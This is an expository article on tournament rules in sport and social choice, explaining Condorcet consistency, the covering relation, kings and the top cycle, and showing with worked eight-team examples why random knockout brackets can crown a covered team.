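# Condorcet consistency and cover consistency in tournament rules, and why knockout brackets fail the second

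## Tournaments, undefeated teams and random brackets

A tournament rule picks one winner from the results of many two-way contests. The contests may be matches between teams or comparisons between candidates in an election, where one candidate beats another if more voters rank the first above the second. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists compare these rules by which basic requirements they meet. The best-known requirement, Condorcet consistency, is that a team that beats every other team must win. A stricter one, cover consistency, also bars a team from winning if some other team beat it and everyone it beat. The knockout bracket, which eliminates losers until one team remains, is probably the most familiar tournament rule. With a random draw, it satisfies Condorcet consistency but not cover consistency.

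Here, unlike in sport, a "tournament" means a complete record of results in which every pair of teams has met and exactly one of the two has won. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, define a tournament T on n teams as the set of outcomes of all $n(n-1)/2$ games. It is often drawn with a dot for each team and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each game. Since each game can go two ways, there are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible tournaments, which is 8 for three teams and 268,435,456 for eight. Scores are not recorded, so a 1–0 win and a 7–0 win give the same arrow.

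### From ballots to tournaments

An election can also produce a tournament. If an odd number of voters each rank all the candidates without ties, a majority must rank one candidate above the other in every pair. The results of these pairwise comparisons form a tournament.

*Tournament Solutions*, a handbook chapter by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein on choosing winners from such records, gives an example with three voters and five candidates. The first voter's ranking, from best to worst, is a, b, c, e, d. The second's is d, c, a, b, e, and the third's is e, d, b, c, a. Two of the three voters put a above b, so a beats b. Comparing all ten pairs this way shows that d beats a, b and c but loses to e, while e loses to everyone except d. Among the remaining three, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, so the group's comparisons contain a cycle even though no voter's ranking does.

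McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that every pattern of pairwise results is the majority outcome of some set of ballots. Elections can therefore produce any tournament that sport can.

The proof constructs the ballots by adding two voters for each pair of candidates. If a is supposed to beat b, the first voter ranks a first, b second, and then the others in any order. The second voter ranks the others first, in the reverse of that order, then a, then b. Both voters prefer a to b, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. Once this is done for every pair, each intended winner leads by exactly two votes, and there are $n(n-1)$ voters. That number is even, but Brandt and colleagues point out that one extra voter with any ranking makes it odd and cannot overturn a lead of two.

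The recipe uses more voters than necessary: six for a three-candidate cycle that three could produce. Stearns showed in 1959 that $n+2$ voters are enough for any tournament on $n$ candidates, and Erdős and Moser then showed that the necessary number grows in proportion to $n/\log n$. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) gives this history. No fixed number of voters can produce every tournament. Three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven candidates, but not every one on eight. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, showed that five voters can produce every tournament on up to twelve candidates, and they found tournaments on 22 candidates that five voters cannot produce. So any example with eight teams can be turned into an election with eight candidates and only five voters.

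McGarvey's theorem therefore means that results about which teams can win also apply to candidates. If a rule can crown a bad team, there is an election in which the same rule elects a bad candidate. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues, 2019) notes that this correspondence does not extend to incentives. Any tournament rule can serve as a voting rule, but a voter has a small part in every comparison and cares which candidate wins, whereas a team has full control over its own matches, none over anyone else's, and (in the model) cares only about the title.

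### Undefeated teams and cycles

A Condorcet winner is a team that beats every other team. There can be at most one, since two such teams would each have to beat the other. There may also be none. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, then each team has one win and one loss.

The voting version needs only three equal groups of voters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, one third of the voters rank x, y, z, another third rank y, z, x, and the last third rank z, x, y. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by a wide margin of two thirds to one third.

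The Condorcet winner and the Condorcet cycle are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher whose *Essai* of 1785 applied probability theory to collective decisions. According to Swetz and Barnett, in *Mathematical Treasures*, Condorcet objected to plurality voting because a candidate who would win every one-on-one comparison may not have the most first places, and he proposed using the one-on-one comparisons instead. For example, if three voters rank B, A, C, two rank A, B, C and two rank C, A, B, then B has the most first places, but A beats B by four votes to three and C by five to two.

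### Rules and two requirements

Many tournaments have no Condorcet winner, so a rule must also determine the outcome in those cases, and it may use chance to do so. Formally, a tournament rule r takes a tournament T and assigns each team i a probability $r_i(T)$ of being declared the winner, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A deterministic rule gives one team probability 1 and the rest 0. The Copeland rule, for instance, chooses a team with the most wins, with some provision for ties.

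The definition allows many absurd rules. "Player 1 always wins" is a valid tournament rule, as Schneider and colleagues remark, and so is drawing a name from a hat. Two requirements exclude most of them.

Condorcet consistency requires that $r_i(T)=1$ whenever i is a Condorcet winner of T. This is close to essential in sport, where Schneider and colleagues find it hard to imagine a successful competition in which someone wins every match and gets nothing. They are less strict about elections, where the one-on-one comparisons are only implicit and perhaps nobody computes them. The requirement is also weak, because it applies only when a Condorcet winner exists. Of the eight tournaments on three teams, six have one and two are cycles. The share for n teams is $n/2^{n-1}$, which is one in sixteen for eight teams. Condorcet consistency places no restriction on the other fifteen sixteenths, so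 a rule that satisfies it may still choose the worst team in those tournaments.

A rule is monotone if no team can raise its chance of winning the tournament by losing a match it could have won. Suppose i beats j in T, and let T′ be the same tournament with that result reversed. A monotone rule has $r_i(T)\ge r_i(T')$ for every T and every such pair of teams.

The format of the women's badminton doubles at the 2012 London Olympics gave some pairs a reason to lose. Groups of four played round-robins, the top two in each group advanced to a knockout stage, and their group results determined their places in it. After an upset left one of the world's strongest pairs with a low seed, some pairs that had already qualified preferred to lose their last group match to avoid strong opponents in the quarter-finals. Officials disqualified four pairs for trying to lose. Ding, Li and Wang (2026) cite the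 episode in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* as a case of a format working against monotonicity, and Schneider and colleagues note that many voting theorists blamed the format more than the players.

Neither monotonicity nor Condorcet consistency implies the other. Picking the winner uniformly at random is monotone, since results don't affect anyone's chances, but it may not choose an undefeated team. Schvartzman and colleagues built a rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner when there is one but is not monotone. This is a side effect of a design meant to limit match-fixing by groups of teams.

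### The random bracket

Suppose first that the number of teams is a power of two, $n=2^h$. A bracket is then a binary tree with n slots at the bottom and h rounds above them. The winner of each match moves up one level, and the team that reaches the top is champion. The random bracket places the teams in the slots in one of the $n!$ possible orders, each equally likely. T then decides every match, so only the draw is random. A team's winning probability is the fraction of orders in which it becomes champion.

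Swapping the two sides of a match changes nothing, so many of these orders describe the same bracket. There are $n-1$ matches, so each distinct bracket appears $2^{n-1}$ times among the $n!$ orders. Four teams have 24 orders but only 3 distinct brackets, and eight teams have 40,320 orders but only 315.

Suppose that among four teams, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. If the semi-finals are A–B and C–D, A beats C in the final. If they are A–C and B–D, A beats B in the final. If they are A–D and B–C, D eliminates A and then loses the final to B. A random bracket therefore gives A a 2/3 probability of winning and B a 1/3 probability, although each has two wins and one loss against the other three teams.

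When n is not a power of two, the bracket has $2^{\lceil \log_2 n\rceil}$ slots, the next power of two, and byes fill the spare slots. A bye is a dummy team that loses to every real team, so a team that draws one advances to the next round. Five teams need eight slots and three byes. The definition places teams and byes at random, so two byes can meet in the first round, and a real team then gets a free pass in the second. With five teams, this happens with probability 3/7. An organiser who places the byes so that no two meet is, strictly, using a different rule.

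In the three-team cycle, the bracket has four slots and one bye, and the team that draws the bye always wins. If A draws it, B beats C in the other semi-final and A beats B in the final. By symmetry, the same happens when B or C draws the bye. Each team wins with probability 1/3, which is about as fair as possible, but the draw decides the winner before any match is played.

The random bracket is Condorcet consistent. A Condorcet winner beats every other team, so whatever the draw, it advances through every round, whether it faces an opponent or a bye. It therefore wins every bracket, and its winning probability is 1.

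Monotonicity is nearly as quick to prove. Suppose that, in a fixed draw, team i deliberately loses to team j, a team it could beat. Whether the two meet depends only on earlier matches, which this choice doesn't affect. If they don't meet, nothing changes, and if they do, i is eliminated. Team i therefore can't gain in any draw, so it can't gain on average over all draws. This argument requires the draw to be independent of the results, a condition the badminton format violated by using group results in the seeding.

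### Matches nobody plays

A bracket uses only a small part of the full record. Each real match eliminates one team, and all but one of the $n$ teams must be eliminated, so every draw has $n-1$ real matches. The full record has $n(n-1)/2$ results, so the bracket uses $2/n$ of them. That is 7 of 28 results for eight teams, and 127 of 8,128 for the 128-player singles draw of a Grand Slam tennis event.

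In the model, unplayed results are still fixed. T records whether team H beats team A even if the draw keeps them apart. Checking whether a bracket meets a criterion means comparing its champion with the complete record, most of which spectators never see. The champion of an eight-team bracket has beaten three opponents, and the bracket alone doesn't show whether it would have beaten the other four. In an election, the ballots settle every comparison in advance, so a chair who ran the candidates through a bracket would leave most of that information unused.

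A match that never takes place arguably has no result, only odds. Schneider and colleagues account for this by drawing the complete tournament T at random and then applying the rule to it as before. This allows for upsets, including linked ones, as when a player has a good day and wins everything. Whatever holds for every fixed tournament also holds on average, which is how they extend their bound on match-fixing to uncertain results. The guarantee for undefeated teams survives as well, since whenever the tournament drawn has a team that beats all the others, that team takes the title. However, the model does not let a result depend on the path through the bracket. Once T is drawn, the result between A and B is the same whether they meet fresh in the first round or exhausted in the final.

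## Proofs that link the criteria

In the worked draw above, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. No team is undefeated, so Condorcet consistency allows any of the four to win. But C has a weak claim, because B beats both C and D, the only team C beats. B therefore covers C, and cover consistency requires that a covered team have zero probability of winning.

### Covering

A team i covers a team j if i beats j and also beats every team that j beats. If $W(i)$ is the set of teams that i beats, this is equivalent to $W(j)\subseteq W(i)$ for two different teams i and j. The inclusion already implies that i beats j, because if j beat i, then i would belong to $W(j)$ and therefore to $W(i)$, and would have to beat itself.

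Schvartzman and colleagues define covering by losses, so i covers j if i beats j and every other team that beats i also beats j. Without ties, this is equivalent to the definition by wins, in which i beats j and every team j beats. Suppose the definition by wins holds, and let k be a team that beats i. If j beat k, then i would beat k too, so k must beat j. Conversely, suppose the definition by losses holds, and let k be a team that j beats. If k beat i, then k would also beat j, which contradicts j beating k, so i must beat k.

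The political scientist Nicholas Miller defined covering in terms of wins in 1980. His later survey, *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (Miller, 2006), attributes the definition in terms of losses to Peter Fishburn's 1977 article on Condorcet social choice functions. Brandt and colleagues credit Miller and Fishburn with independently proposing the uncovered set (the teams that no other team covers), and trace the idea back to a game-theoretic notion that Gillies used in 1959. However, Moulin (1986), in *Choosing from a Tournament*, finds the definition in an earlier article by Miller, published in 1977.

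Covering is transitive. If i covers j and j covers k, then $W(k)\subseteq W(j)\subseteq W(i)$, so i beats everyone k beats. It also beats k, since k is in $W(j)$.

A covering team always has more wins than the team it covers, because $W(i)$ contains all of $W(j)$ and also j itself. So nobody covers a team with the most wins, which means the uncovered set is never empty and the Copeland rule always picks from it. But a team with a low score isn't necessarily covered. C and D have one win each, yet nobody covers D, because D beat A and neither B nor C did.

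Every covered team j is covered by some uncovered team. Let i be a team with the most wins among those that cover j. If another team k covered i, then k would also cover j, by transitivity, and would have more wins than i, which contradicts the choice of i.

### Kings

A king is a team that, for each opponent, either beats that opponent or beats a team that does. A team is a king if and only if it is uncovered. Team i does not cover team j exactly when j beats i or beats some team that beats i. So j is uncovered when this holds for every other team i, which is the definition of a king.

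The idea came from biology, more than twenty years before covering was introduced. According to *Kings in Tournaments* (Yu, Di and Lin, 2006), the mathematical biologist H. G. Landau was studying dominance in animal societies, and proved in *On dominance relations and the structure of animal societies* (1953) that an individual who dominates the most others is always a king. In terms of covering, this means that a team with the most wins is uncovered.

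The two-step description also gives a quick way to compute the uncovered set, which Moulin describes. Make a table with a row and a column for each team, and enter 1 where the row team beats the column team, 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Then multiply the table by itself. For A, B, C and D, in that order,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3&2\\1&1&2&3\\1&0&1&2\\2&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

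An entry of $M^2$ is zero exactly when the row team can't reach the column team in two wins or fewer. The only zero is in C's row and B's column, so C is the only covered team, and only B covers it.

Whether one team covers another depends on the whole field. Moulin proved that any tournament without a Condorcet winner can be the complete uncovered set of a larger one. For example, suppose each of the four teams has a copy, A′ to D′, and the copies' results against each other match the originals'. Each original beats every copy except its own, to which it loses. B no longer covers C, because C beats B′ and B′ beats B. In the field of eight, all four originals are uncovered and all four copies are covered. If the copies are removed, B covers C again. Cover consistency excludes only the teams that are covered in the full field, so a rule that satisfies it can choose C as the winner of the larger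 tournament.

### When only one team is uncovered

A team is the only uncovered team exactly when it is a Condorcet winner. Suppose i is the only uncovered team. Every other team is covered by some uncovered team, which must be i, so i beats everyone. Conversely, an undefeated team covers all the others, and no team covers it because none beats it. Moulin credits this theorem to Miller's 1977 article. Schvartzman and colleagues restate it and prove it with a diagram in which an arrow runs from each team to every team it covers. Covering has no cycles, so a walk backwards along the arrows must end at an uncovered team.

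Every cover-consistent rule is therefore Condorcet consistent. If a team is undefeated, both criteria require it to win with probability 1. They can differ only when every team has lost at least once, in which case cover consistency still rules out a win by any covered team.

In that situation at least three teams are uncovered. This follows because every team that has lost a match has lost to some king, a theorem that Yu and colleagues attribute to J. W. Moon. To prove the theorem, let a be a team that has lost, and let S be the set of teams that beat it. Choose a team b from S with the most wins against other members of S. By Landau's theorem, b reaches everyone in S in at most two wins. It beats a directly and reaches the remaining teams through a, which beat every other team outside S. So b is a king.

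A tournament cannot have exactly two kings. Suppose it did, and call them x and y, where x beat y. An undefeated player is always the only king, so x must have lost to someone. By Moon's theorem, x then lost to a king. That king would have to be y, but y lost to x, which is a contradiction.

The two criteria allow the same winners in every three-team tournament, since a three-team cycle has no covered team. They differ in half of the 64 possible tournaments on four teams. A Condorcet winner exists in 32 of these, and each of the other 32 has exactly one covered team. Eight of those without a Condorcet winner consist of a three-team cycle and a fourth team that lost every match. The remaining 24 are the tournament of A, B, C and D with the names permuted.

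### The top cycle and the chain of implications

A third criterion lies between the two. It is based on the top cycle, the smallest non-empty group of teams whose members all beat everyone outside it. Such a group always exists, since the whole field qualifies trivially. There is only one smallest group because, of any two qualifying groups, one must contain the other. Otherwise each group would have a member that the other lacked, and those two members would have to beat each other, which is impossible.

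The top cycle is also the set of teams that can reach every other team by a chain of wins, however long. A team outside the top cycle cannot reach any member, because outsiders never beat members. Conversely, a member t can reach every other team. Any team that t cannot reach must beat t and every team t can reach, since otherwise t could reach it. If such teams existed, they would form a qualifying group without t. But every qualifying group contains the smallest one, the top cycle, which includes t.

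A king can reach every other team in at most two wins, so every king is in the top cycle. But a team in the top cycle may not be a king. In the four-team example, all four teams are in the top cycle because A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but C is not a king because it needs three wins to reach B.

Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024), in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, call a rule top-cycle consistent if no team outside the top cycle ever wins with positive probability. They prove that

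$$\text{cover consistency}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{top-cycle consistency}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{Condorcet consistency}.$$

Cover consistency implies top-cycle consistency. Let i be in the top cycle and j outside it. Then i beats j. Everyone j beats is also outside the top cycle, so i beats them too. Thus i covers j, and a cover-consistent rule gives j no chance of winning. Top-cycle consistency in turn implies Condorcet consistency. A Condorcet winner beats everyone else, so it is the only member of the top cycle and must win with probability 1.

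Examples with four teams show that the converse of each implication is false. The rule that chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise picks a team uniformly at random, is Condorcet consistent. But if three teams form a cycle and a fourth loses to all of them, this rule gives the fourth team a 1/4 chance of winning, although it is outside the top cycle. A rule that picks uniformly at random from the top cycle never chooses such a team, but it can choose a covered one. A, B, C and D are all in the top cycle, so it gives C a 1/4 chance although B covers C.

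In larger fields, the top cycle can exclude few teams or none. Moulin's example ranks n teams from 1 to n and lets every team beat all those ranked below it, except that team n beats team 1. That single upset puts every team in the top cycle. But team 2 covers teams 3 through n−1, which leaves only teams 1, 2 and n uncovered. With 100 teams, cover consistency therefore excludes 97, while top-cycle consistency excludes none. The four-team example is the smallest case of this pattern.

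Pennock and colleagues also strengthen top-cycle consistency with a condition called dominant sub-tournament consistency. It applies when every member of a group beats everyone outside it, and requires each member's winning probability to stay the same when the outsiders leave. This implies top-cycle consistency, because the members' probabilities already add up to 1 without the outsiders. It doesn't imply cover consistency, because drawing a winner at random from the top cycle satisfies the condition but can crown C.

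### Candidates whom every voter ranks below another

In an election, candidate a Pareto-dominates candidate b if every voter prefers a to b. In that case, a also covers b. Since every voter prefers a to b, a beats b. If b beats another candidate c, then a majority ranks b above c. Those voters all rank a above b, so they also rank a above c, and a beats c. A cover-consistent rule therefore never elects b, which means that its winner is always Pareto optimal, i.e. not Pareto-dominated by any other candidate.

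Top-cycle consistency does not prevent a rule from choosing an alternative that every voter ranks below another. Moulin shows this with three ballots taken from Fishburn. With the names changed to match the teams above, the rankings are B, C, D, A; A, B, C, D; and D, A, B, C. The majority comparisons are the same as in the four-team example, so C is in the top cycle, yet all three voters rank B above C. Han and Deemen trace this objection to a 1977 article by Deb, and present Miller's uncovered set as a response to both the objection and the top cycle's size.

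If every voter prefers a to b, then a covers b, but a can also cover b when some voters prefer b. Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein (2016), in *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality*, proved that for every set of ballots there is another with the same majority comparisons in which the Pareto-optimal candidates are exactly the uncovered ones. With this second set of ballots, every covered candidate has a rival whom all voters prefer.

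The proof extends McGarvey's method of adding voters in pairs. It assigns each covered candidate to one uncovered candidate that covers it, and every voter ranks the covering candidate above the covered one. The first two voters disagree on every other comparison. For each of those comparisons, the proof adds two voters who both favour the intended winner. These two disagree on nearly everything else, and where they do agree, their shared preference matches the tournament. Repeating one ballot then makes the number of voters odd without changing the winner of any comparison.

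If a rule uses only the tournament and gives a covered candidate some chance of winning, that candidate has the same chance in the election with the same tournament where every voter prefers a particular rival. For rules of this kind, never electing a Pareto-dominated candidate is therefore the same requirement as cover consistency. A rule that uses the full ballots can avoid Pareto-dominated candidates and still elect some covered ones, because it can check directly whether the voters are unanimous.

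The equivalence depends on letting the number of voters vary. Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein used a computer to find a tournament with a single covered candidate that three voters can produce. Producing it takes five voters if they must all rank the covered candidate below the same rival. With exactly three voters, a rule could therefore elect this candidate in that tournament without going against a unanimous preference. The ballots also cannot always make every covering relation unanimous at once, at least when ties are allowed. In one six-candidate example, the computer listed the 22 rankings that respect all the covering relations and showed that no combination of them reproduces the ties. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that each covered candidate have one rival whom every voter prefers.

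Moulin proved a result about methods that select a set of acceptable winners from any group of candidates, treat the candidates alike and use only the results within the group. If such a method is Condorcet consistent and satisfies "expansion", meaning that a candidate selected from each of two groups is also selected from their union, then it must select every uncovered candidate.

Let a be uncovered, and therefore a king. For each b that a beats, the method selects a from the pair {a, b}. For each b that beats a, some c loses to a and beats b. These three form a cycle, so equal treatment requires the method to select all three. Together, the pairs and triples make up the whole field, so by expansion the method selects a from the field. Combined with the theorem on Pareto optimality, this shows that a method that meets Moulin's conditions and never selects a Pareto-dominated candidate must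 select exactly the uncovered set.

### Ties

Ties can occur when the number of voters is even or when voters are indifferent between candidates, and the two wordings of covering can then give opposite results. Suppose x ties with everyone, while y loses to v and beats z. Nobody beats x, so it is trivially true that everyone who beats x also beats y, and x covers y under the wording based on losses. But x also beats nobody, so it is trivially true that y beats everyone x beats, and y covers x under the wording based on wins.

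Miller lists ten definitions of covering that are equivalent when there are no majority ties but differ when there are. He considers Richard McKelvey's 1986 definition the most authoritative. It says that x covers y if x beats y, everyone who beats x also beats y, and x beats everyone y beats. Under this definition, neither x nor y covers the other in the example. Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein use McKelvey's definition, which is why their theorem holds even with majority ties.

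The choice of definition can greatly change which alternatives are uncovered. Miller cites work by Elizabeth Penn on a game in which players vote on how to divide a dollar. Under McKelvey's definition, every Pareto-optimal division is uncovered. If x only has to beat y and every division y beats in order to cover y, the uncovered divisions are exactly those that give something to more than half the players.

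### What a random bracket guarantees

A random bracket picks its champion from the top cycle with probability 1, because this happens under every draw. Members of the top cycle beat all outsiders and byes, so only another member can eliminate a member. Each such match leaves one member in the competition, so at least one survives every round and the champion is a member. Moulin proves the same for knockout trees of every shape, including lopsided ones.

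This places the random bracket at least at the middle level of the chain of criteria. The same guarantee also follows from the bracket's structure. Every eliminated team lost to a team that either became champion or lost in a later round, so a sequence of wins leads from the champion to every other team. In a bracket with h rounds, this sequence has at most h wins. A king must reach every other team in at most two wins, which a two-round bracket guarantees but a three-round bracket does not.

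## Counterexamples with eight slots

### Why a covered champion needs three rounds

Suppose that team i covers team j, but j wins a bracket anyway. Some team k must have knocked i out, and k isn't j, because i beats j. Every team that beats i also beats j, so k beats j too, and j can only become champion if another team, l, knocks k out first. Since l isn't the champion, l must also lose, either to j or to another team that loses later.

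These three defeats happen in three different rounds, because k must beat i before it loses to l, and l must beat k before it loses to anyone. So i loses in round 1 at the earliest, k in round 2 and l in round 3. A bracket with four slots has only two rounds, so a covered team never wins it. Byes don't affect the argument, because a bye never eliminates a real team. The random bracket is therefore cover consistent with four teams or fewer.

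An eight-slot bracket has exactly three rounds, so if i covers the champion j, some team k must beat i in round 1, a team l must beat k in the semi-final, and j must beat l in the final. Since i beats j and everyone j beats, i also beats l, and k beats j, which settles every result among the four teams. These are the results of the earlier four-team example, with A as k, B as i, C as j and D as l, so every eight-slot bracket with a covered champion contains a copy of that example.

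The same conclusion follows from drawing a finished bracket as a tree, with the champion at the root and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each match. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses such trees to study when an organiser can find a draw that makes a chosen player win. The tree for a whole bracket consists of the trees for its two halves, joined by an arrow from the champion to the beaten finalist. Everyone in the losing half is therefore one step further from the champion than from the beaten finalist. The number of slots at each distance thus follows Pascal's triangle, and in a bracket with h rounds, $\binom{h}{d}$ slots are exactly d wins away from the champion.

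In an eight-slot bracket, the numbers of teams zero, one, two and three wins away from the champion are 1, 3, 3 and 1. A team that covers the champion must beat the champion and everyone the champion beats. This rules out the three teams the champion beat directly and the three teams that those opponents beat. Only the remaining team can cover the champion, and it lost in the first round to the semi-finalist that the runner-up then beat. A team covered by two or more others therefore can't win an eight-slot bracket under any draw.

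### The smallest failure

Five teams are enough, because a field of five already needs eight slots. Teams 1 to 4 are teams A to D from the four-team example, so 1 beats 2 and 3, 2 beats 3 and 4, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. Team 5 loses to all of them. Team 2 covers team 3 because it beats 3 and also beats 4 and 5, the only teams that 3 beats.

Suppose the draw pairs 1 with 2 and gives each of the other three teams a bye, with 4 in the same half as 1 and 2. Team 1 beats 2 in the only first-round match. In the semi-finals, 4 beats 1 and 3 beats 5. Team 3 then beats 4 in the final to win the tournament. No two byes meet in this draw, so keeping the byes apart doesn't avoid the problem. If the byes can fall anywhere, 3 may have an even easier path. When 1, 2, 4 and 5 are in one half and 3 is in the other with all three byes, 3 only has to beat 4 in the final.

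Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021), in *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments*, use the same five-team tournament to illustrate k-kings, which are teams that can reach every other team through a chain of at most k wins. The uncovered teams are therefore the 2-kings. The five teams have 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0 wins, and one of the teams with two wins, which corresponds to 3 here, is a 3-king but not a 2-king.

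The failure also occurs in larger fields. Suppose any number of extra teams each lose to teams 1, 2, 3 and 4. A random draw can place teams 1 to 4 in one section of eight slots so that 1 meets 2, then 4 meets 1, then 3 meets 4. Team 3 wins the section and faces only extra teams or byes afterwards, so it wins the tournament. The random bracket therefore fails cover consistency for every number of teams from five upwards, because one such draw is enough to violate the criterion, however rarely it occurs.

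### A champion with three wins and four losses

The first published counterexample in this line of work, from Schvartzman and colleagues, has eight teams and no byes. The teams are A to H, and their results are unrelated to those of the earlier A to D. Team A beats exactly B, C and E. Team H beats exactly A, B, C and E. C beats D, and E beats both F and G. These conditions settle 16 of the 28 results. The other 12 can go either way, so the example describes 4,096 tournaments.

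The first-round pairs are A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H. A beats B, C beats D and E beats F. G beats H, since G is not one of the four teams H can beat. In the semi-finals A beats C, and E beats G. A then beats E in the final.

H covers A because it beats A and everyone A beats (B, C and E). As in the chain from the general argument, G knocks out H, E knocks out G, and A knocks out E.

A is about as weak as a champion can be. Wang and colleagues note that the winner of a knockout among n teams must win $\log_2 n$ matches, which is three for eight teams. A beats only three teams in the complete record, and the draw matches it with those three. It would lose to D, F, G or H, but C eliminates D, E eliminates F and G, and G eliminates H. So A wins the title with a record of three wins and four losses, while H, with four wins and three losses, goes out in the first round.

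The teams in any finished eight-team knockout can be labelled to match the example. A is the champion, and B, C and E are the opponents it beat, in the order it met them. D is the team C beat in the first round, F and G are the teams E beat in the first round and the semi-final, and H is the team G beat in the first round. The seven matches played then have the same results as in the example. The 21 unplayed matches could also match the example, which would make A covered, or they could leave A undefeated, which would make it uncovered. So the results of an eight-team knockout alone never settle whether the champion is covered.

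### A simpler example

Pennock and colleagues give an eight-team example that is easier to remember. Teams 1 to 4 have the same results against each other as above, and all four beat each of teams 5 to 8. The results among teams 5 to 8 don't matter. Team 3 beats only teams 4 to 8. Team 2 beats all of those teams and also beats 3, so 2 covers 3.

Team 3 wins with the draw 1, 2, 4, 5, 3, 6, 7, 8. In the first round, 1 beats 2, 4 beats 5, 3 beats 6, and either 7 or 8 advances. In the semi-finals, 4 beats 1, and 3 beats the winner of 7 and 8. In the final, 3 beats 4.

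Team 3 would have lost to either 1 or 2, but 1 eliminated 2, 4 eliminated 1, and 3 could beat 4. If the top four had played alone, 3 could not have won, because 4 was the only one of them it could beat and a two-round bracket requires two wins. Teams 5 to 8 have no chance of winning the title, but 3 gets the extra wins it needs by beating them.

They do the same for team 4. In the order 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8, team 1 beats 2 and then 3, while 4 beats 6 and then 7 or 8, and 4 beats 1 in the final. Nobody covers 4, so this win doesn't violate cover consistency. But 4 also has no chance of winning when the top four play alone, so adding four weaker teams has changed the winning probabilities within the top group. Pennock and colleagues use this second draw to show that the random bracket also fails dominant sub-tournament consistency, which requires those probabilities to stay the same when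 weaker teams are added.

Whether 2 covers 3 depends on the 13 matches that involve at least one of them. The bracket fails because it includes only four of these: 3's three wins and 2's loss to 1. It leaves out all six of 2's wins. Team 1 would have beaten 3 as well, so 2's early exit is no evidence that 3 is better.

A larger draw leaves more players who might cover the champion. In a 128-player draw, the champion beats seven opponents, who between them have beaten another 21 players. None of these 28 can cover the champion, because each lost either to the champion or to someone the champion beat. The results don't show whether any of the other 99 would beat the champion and all seven of the champion's opponents.

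### Electing a candidate whom every voter ranks below another

Voting theorists call a knockout vote the Cup rule, as in *Distributed Monitoring of Election Winners* (2018).

Three voters are enough to turn the example of Pennock and colleagues into an election:

- Voter P ranks the candidates 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8.
- Voter Q ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, 6, 7, 8.
- Voter R ranks them 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8.

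With candidates 5 to 8 removed, these are the three ballots that Moulin used against top-cycle consistency. Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015) also uses them, under other names. A knockout vote in the order 1, 2, 4, 5, 3, 6, 7, 8 goes as follows.

| Round | Vote | Winner | Votes | Voters for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 against 2 | 1 | 2–1 | P and R |
| First | 4 against 5 | 4 | 3–0 | all |
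| First | 3 against 6 | 3 | 3–0 | all |
| First | 7 against 8 | 7 | 3–0 | all |
| Semi-final | 1 against 4 | 4 | 2–1 | Q and R |
| Semi-final | 3 against 7 | 3 | 3–0 | all |
| Final | 3 against 4 | 3 | 2–1 | P and Q |

Candidate 3 wins, although all three voters rank 2 above 3. Candidates 2 and 3 never face each other, so there is no vote on the only pair among the top four that all three voters rank the same way. A different pair of voters decides each of the three close votes, and every voter is on the winning side in two of them. The size of the electorate doesn't matter, because if a million voters cast each ballot, every close vote still splits two to one and 3 still wins.

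Because every voter prefers 2 to 3, this case is harder to defend than ordinary covering, where some voters may prefer the covered candidate.

A committee can get the same result with only four proposals if it votes on them one at a time. Miller quotes the economist Duncan Black's account of "ordinary committee procedure", in which an amendment faces the original motion, the survivor faces the next amendment, and so on. Pennock and colleagues give the order 2, 1, 4, 3, in which proposal 1 defeats 2, then 4 defeats 1, then 3 defeats 4. This is a lopsided bracket with four entrants and three rounds, which is enough for the chain of defeats. A balanced four-team bracket cannot produce this result because it has only two rounds. The number of entrants matters only because a balanced bracket needs more than four to reach a third round.

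De Baets and De Santis (2024) show in *Knockout Tournaments Admitting All Candidates as Winners* that with four candidates, at least one candidate loses under every draw. There are only six pairwise comparisons, and a champion must win two, so at most three candidates can win enough. With eight candidates, they construct a set of nine ballots for which every candidate wins under some draw. No candidate in that election covers another, so the draw can make any of the eight win without violating cover consistency.

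Candidate 3 wins if everyone votes at each stage for whichever of the two candidates they prefer, but voter R has a reason not to. R prefers 4 to 1 and so votes for 4 in their semi-final, but 4 then loses the final to 3, whom R ranks below 1, 2 and 4. If R votes for 1 instead and the others vote as before, 1 reaches the final and beats 3 by two votes to one.

Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, analyses voters who look ahead in this way and finds that, under some arrangements of the votes, an equilibrium can still end in an outcome worse for everyone than some alternative. This can't happen when the votes successively eliminate alternatives. Teams in a knockout have no comparable remedy, since 4 can avoid eliminating 1 only by giving up its own chance of the title.

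## Exact probabilities of a covered winner

A rule violates cover consistency if a covered team wins under even one draw, so a counterexample doesn't show how often a covered team wins a random bracket. That probability can be worked out by hand for the eight-team example from Pennock and colleagues, in which team 2 covers team 3. Team 3 wins 12 of the 315 distinct brackets, including the one in their example.

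### The eight-team example

Team 3 wins only through the chain of defeats described earlier: 1 beats 2 in the first round, 4 beats 1 in the semi-final, and 3 beats 4 in the final. The draw has to do three things:

- It must pair 1 with 2. Team 1 is equally likely to meet any of the seven others, so the probability is 1/7.
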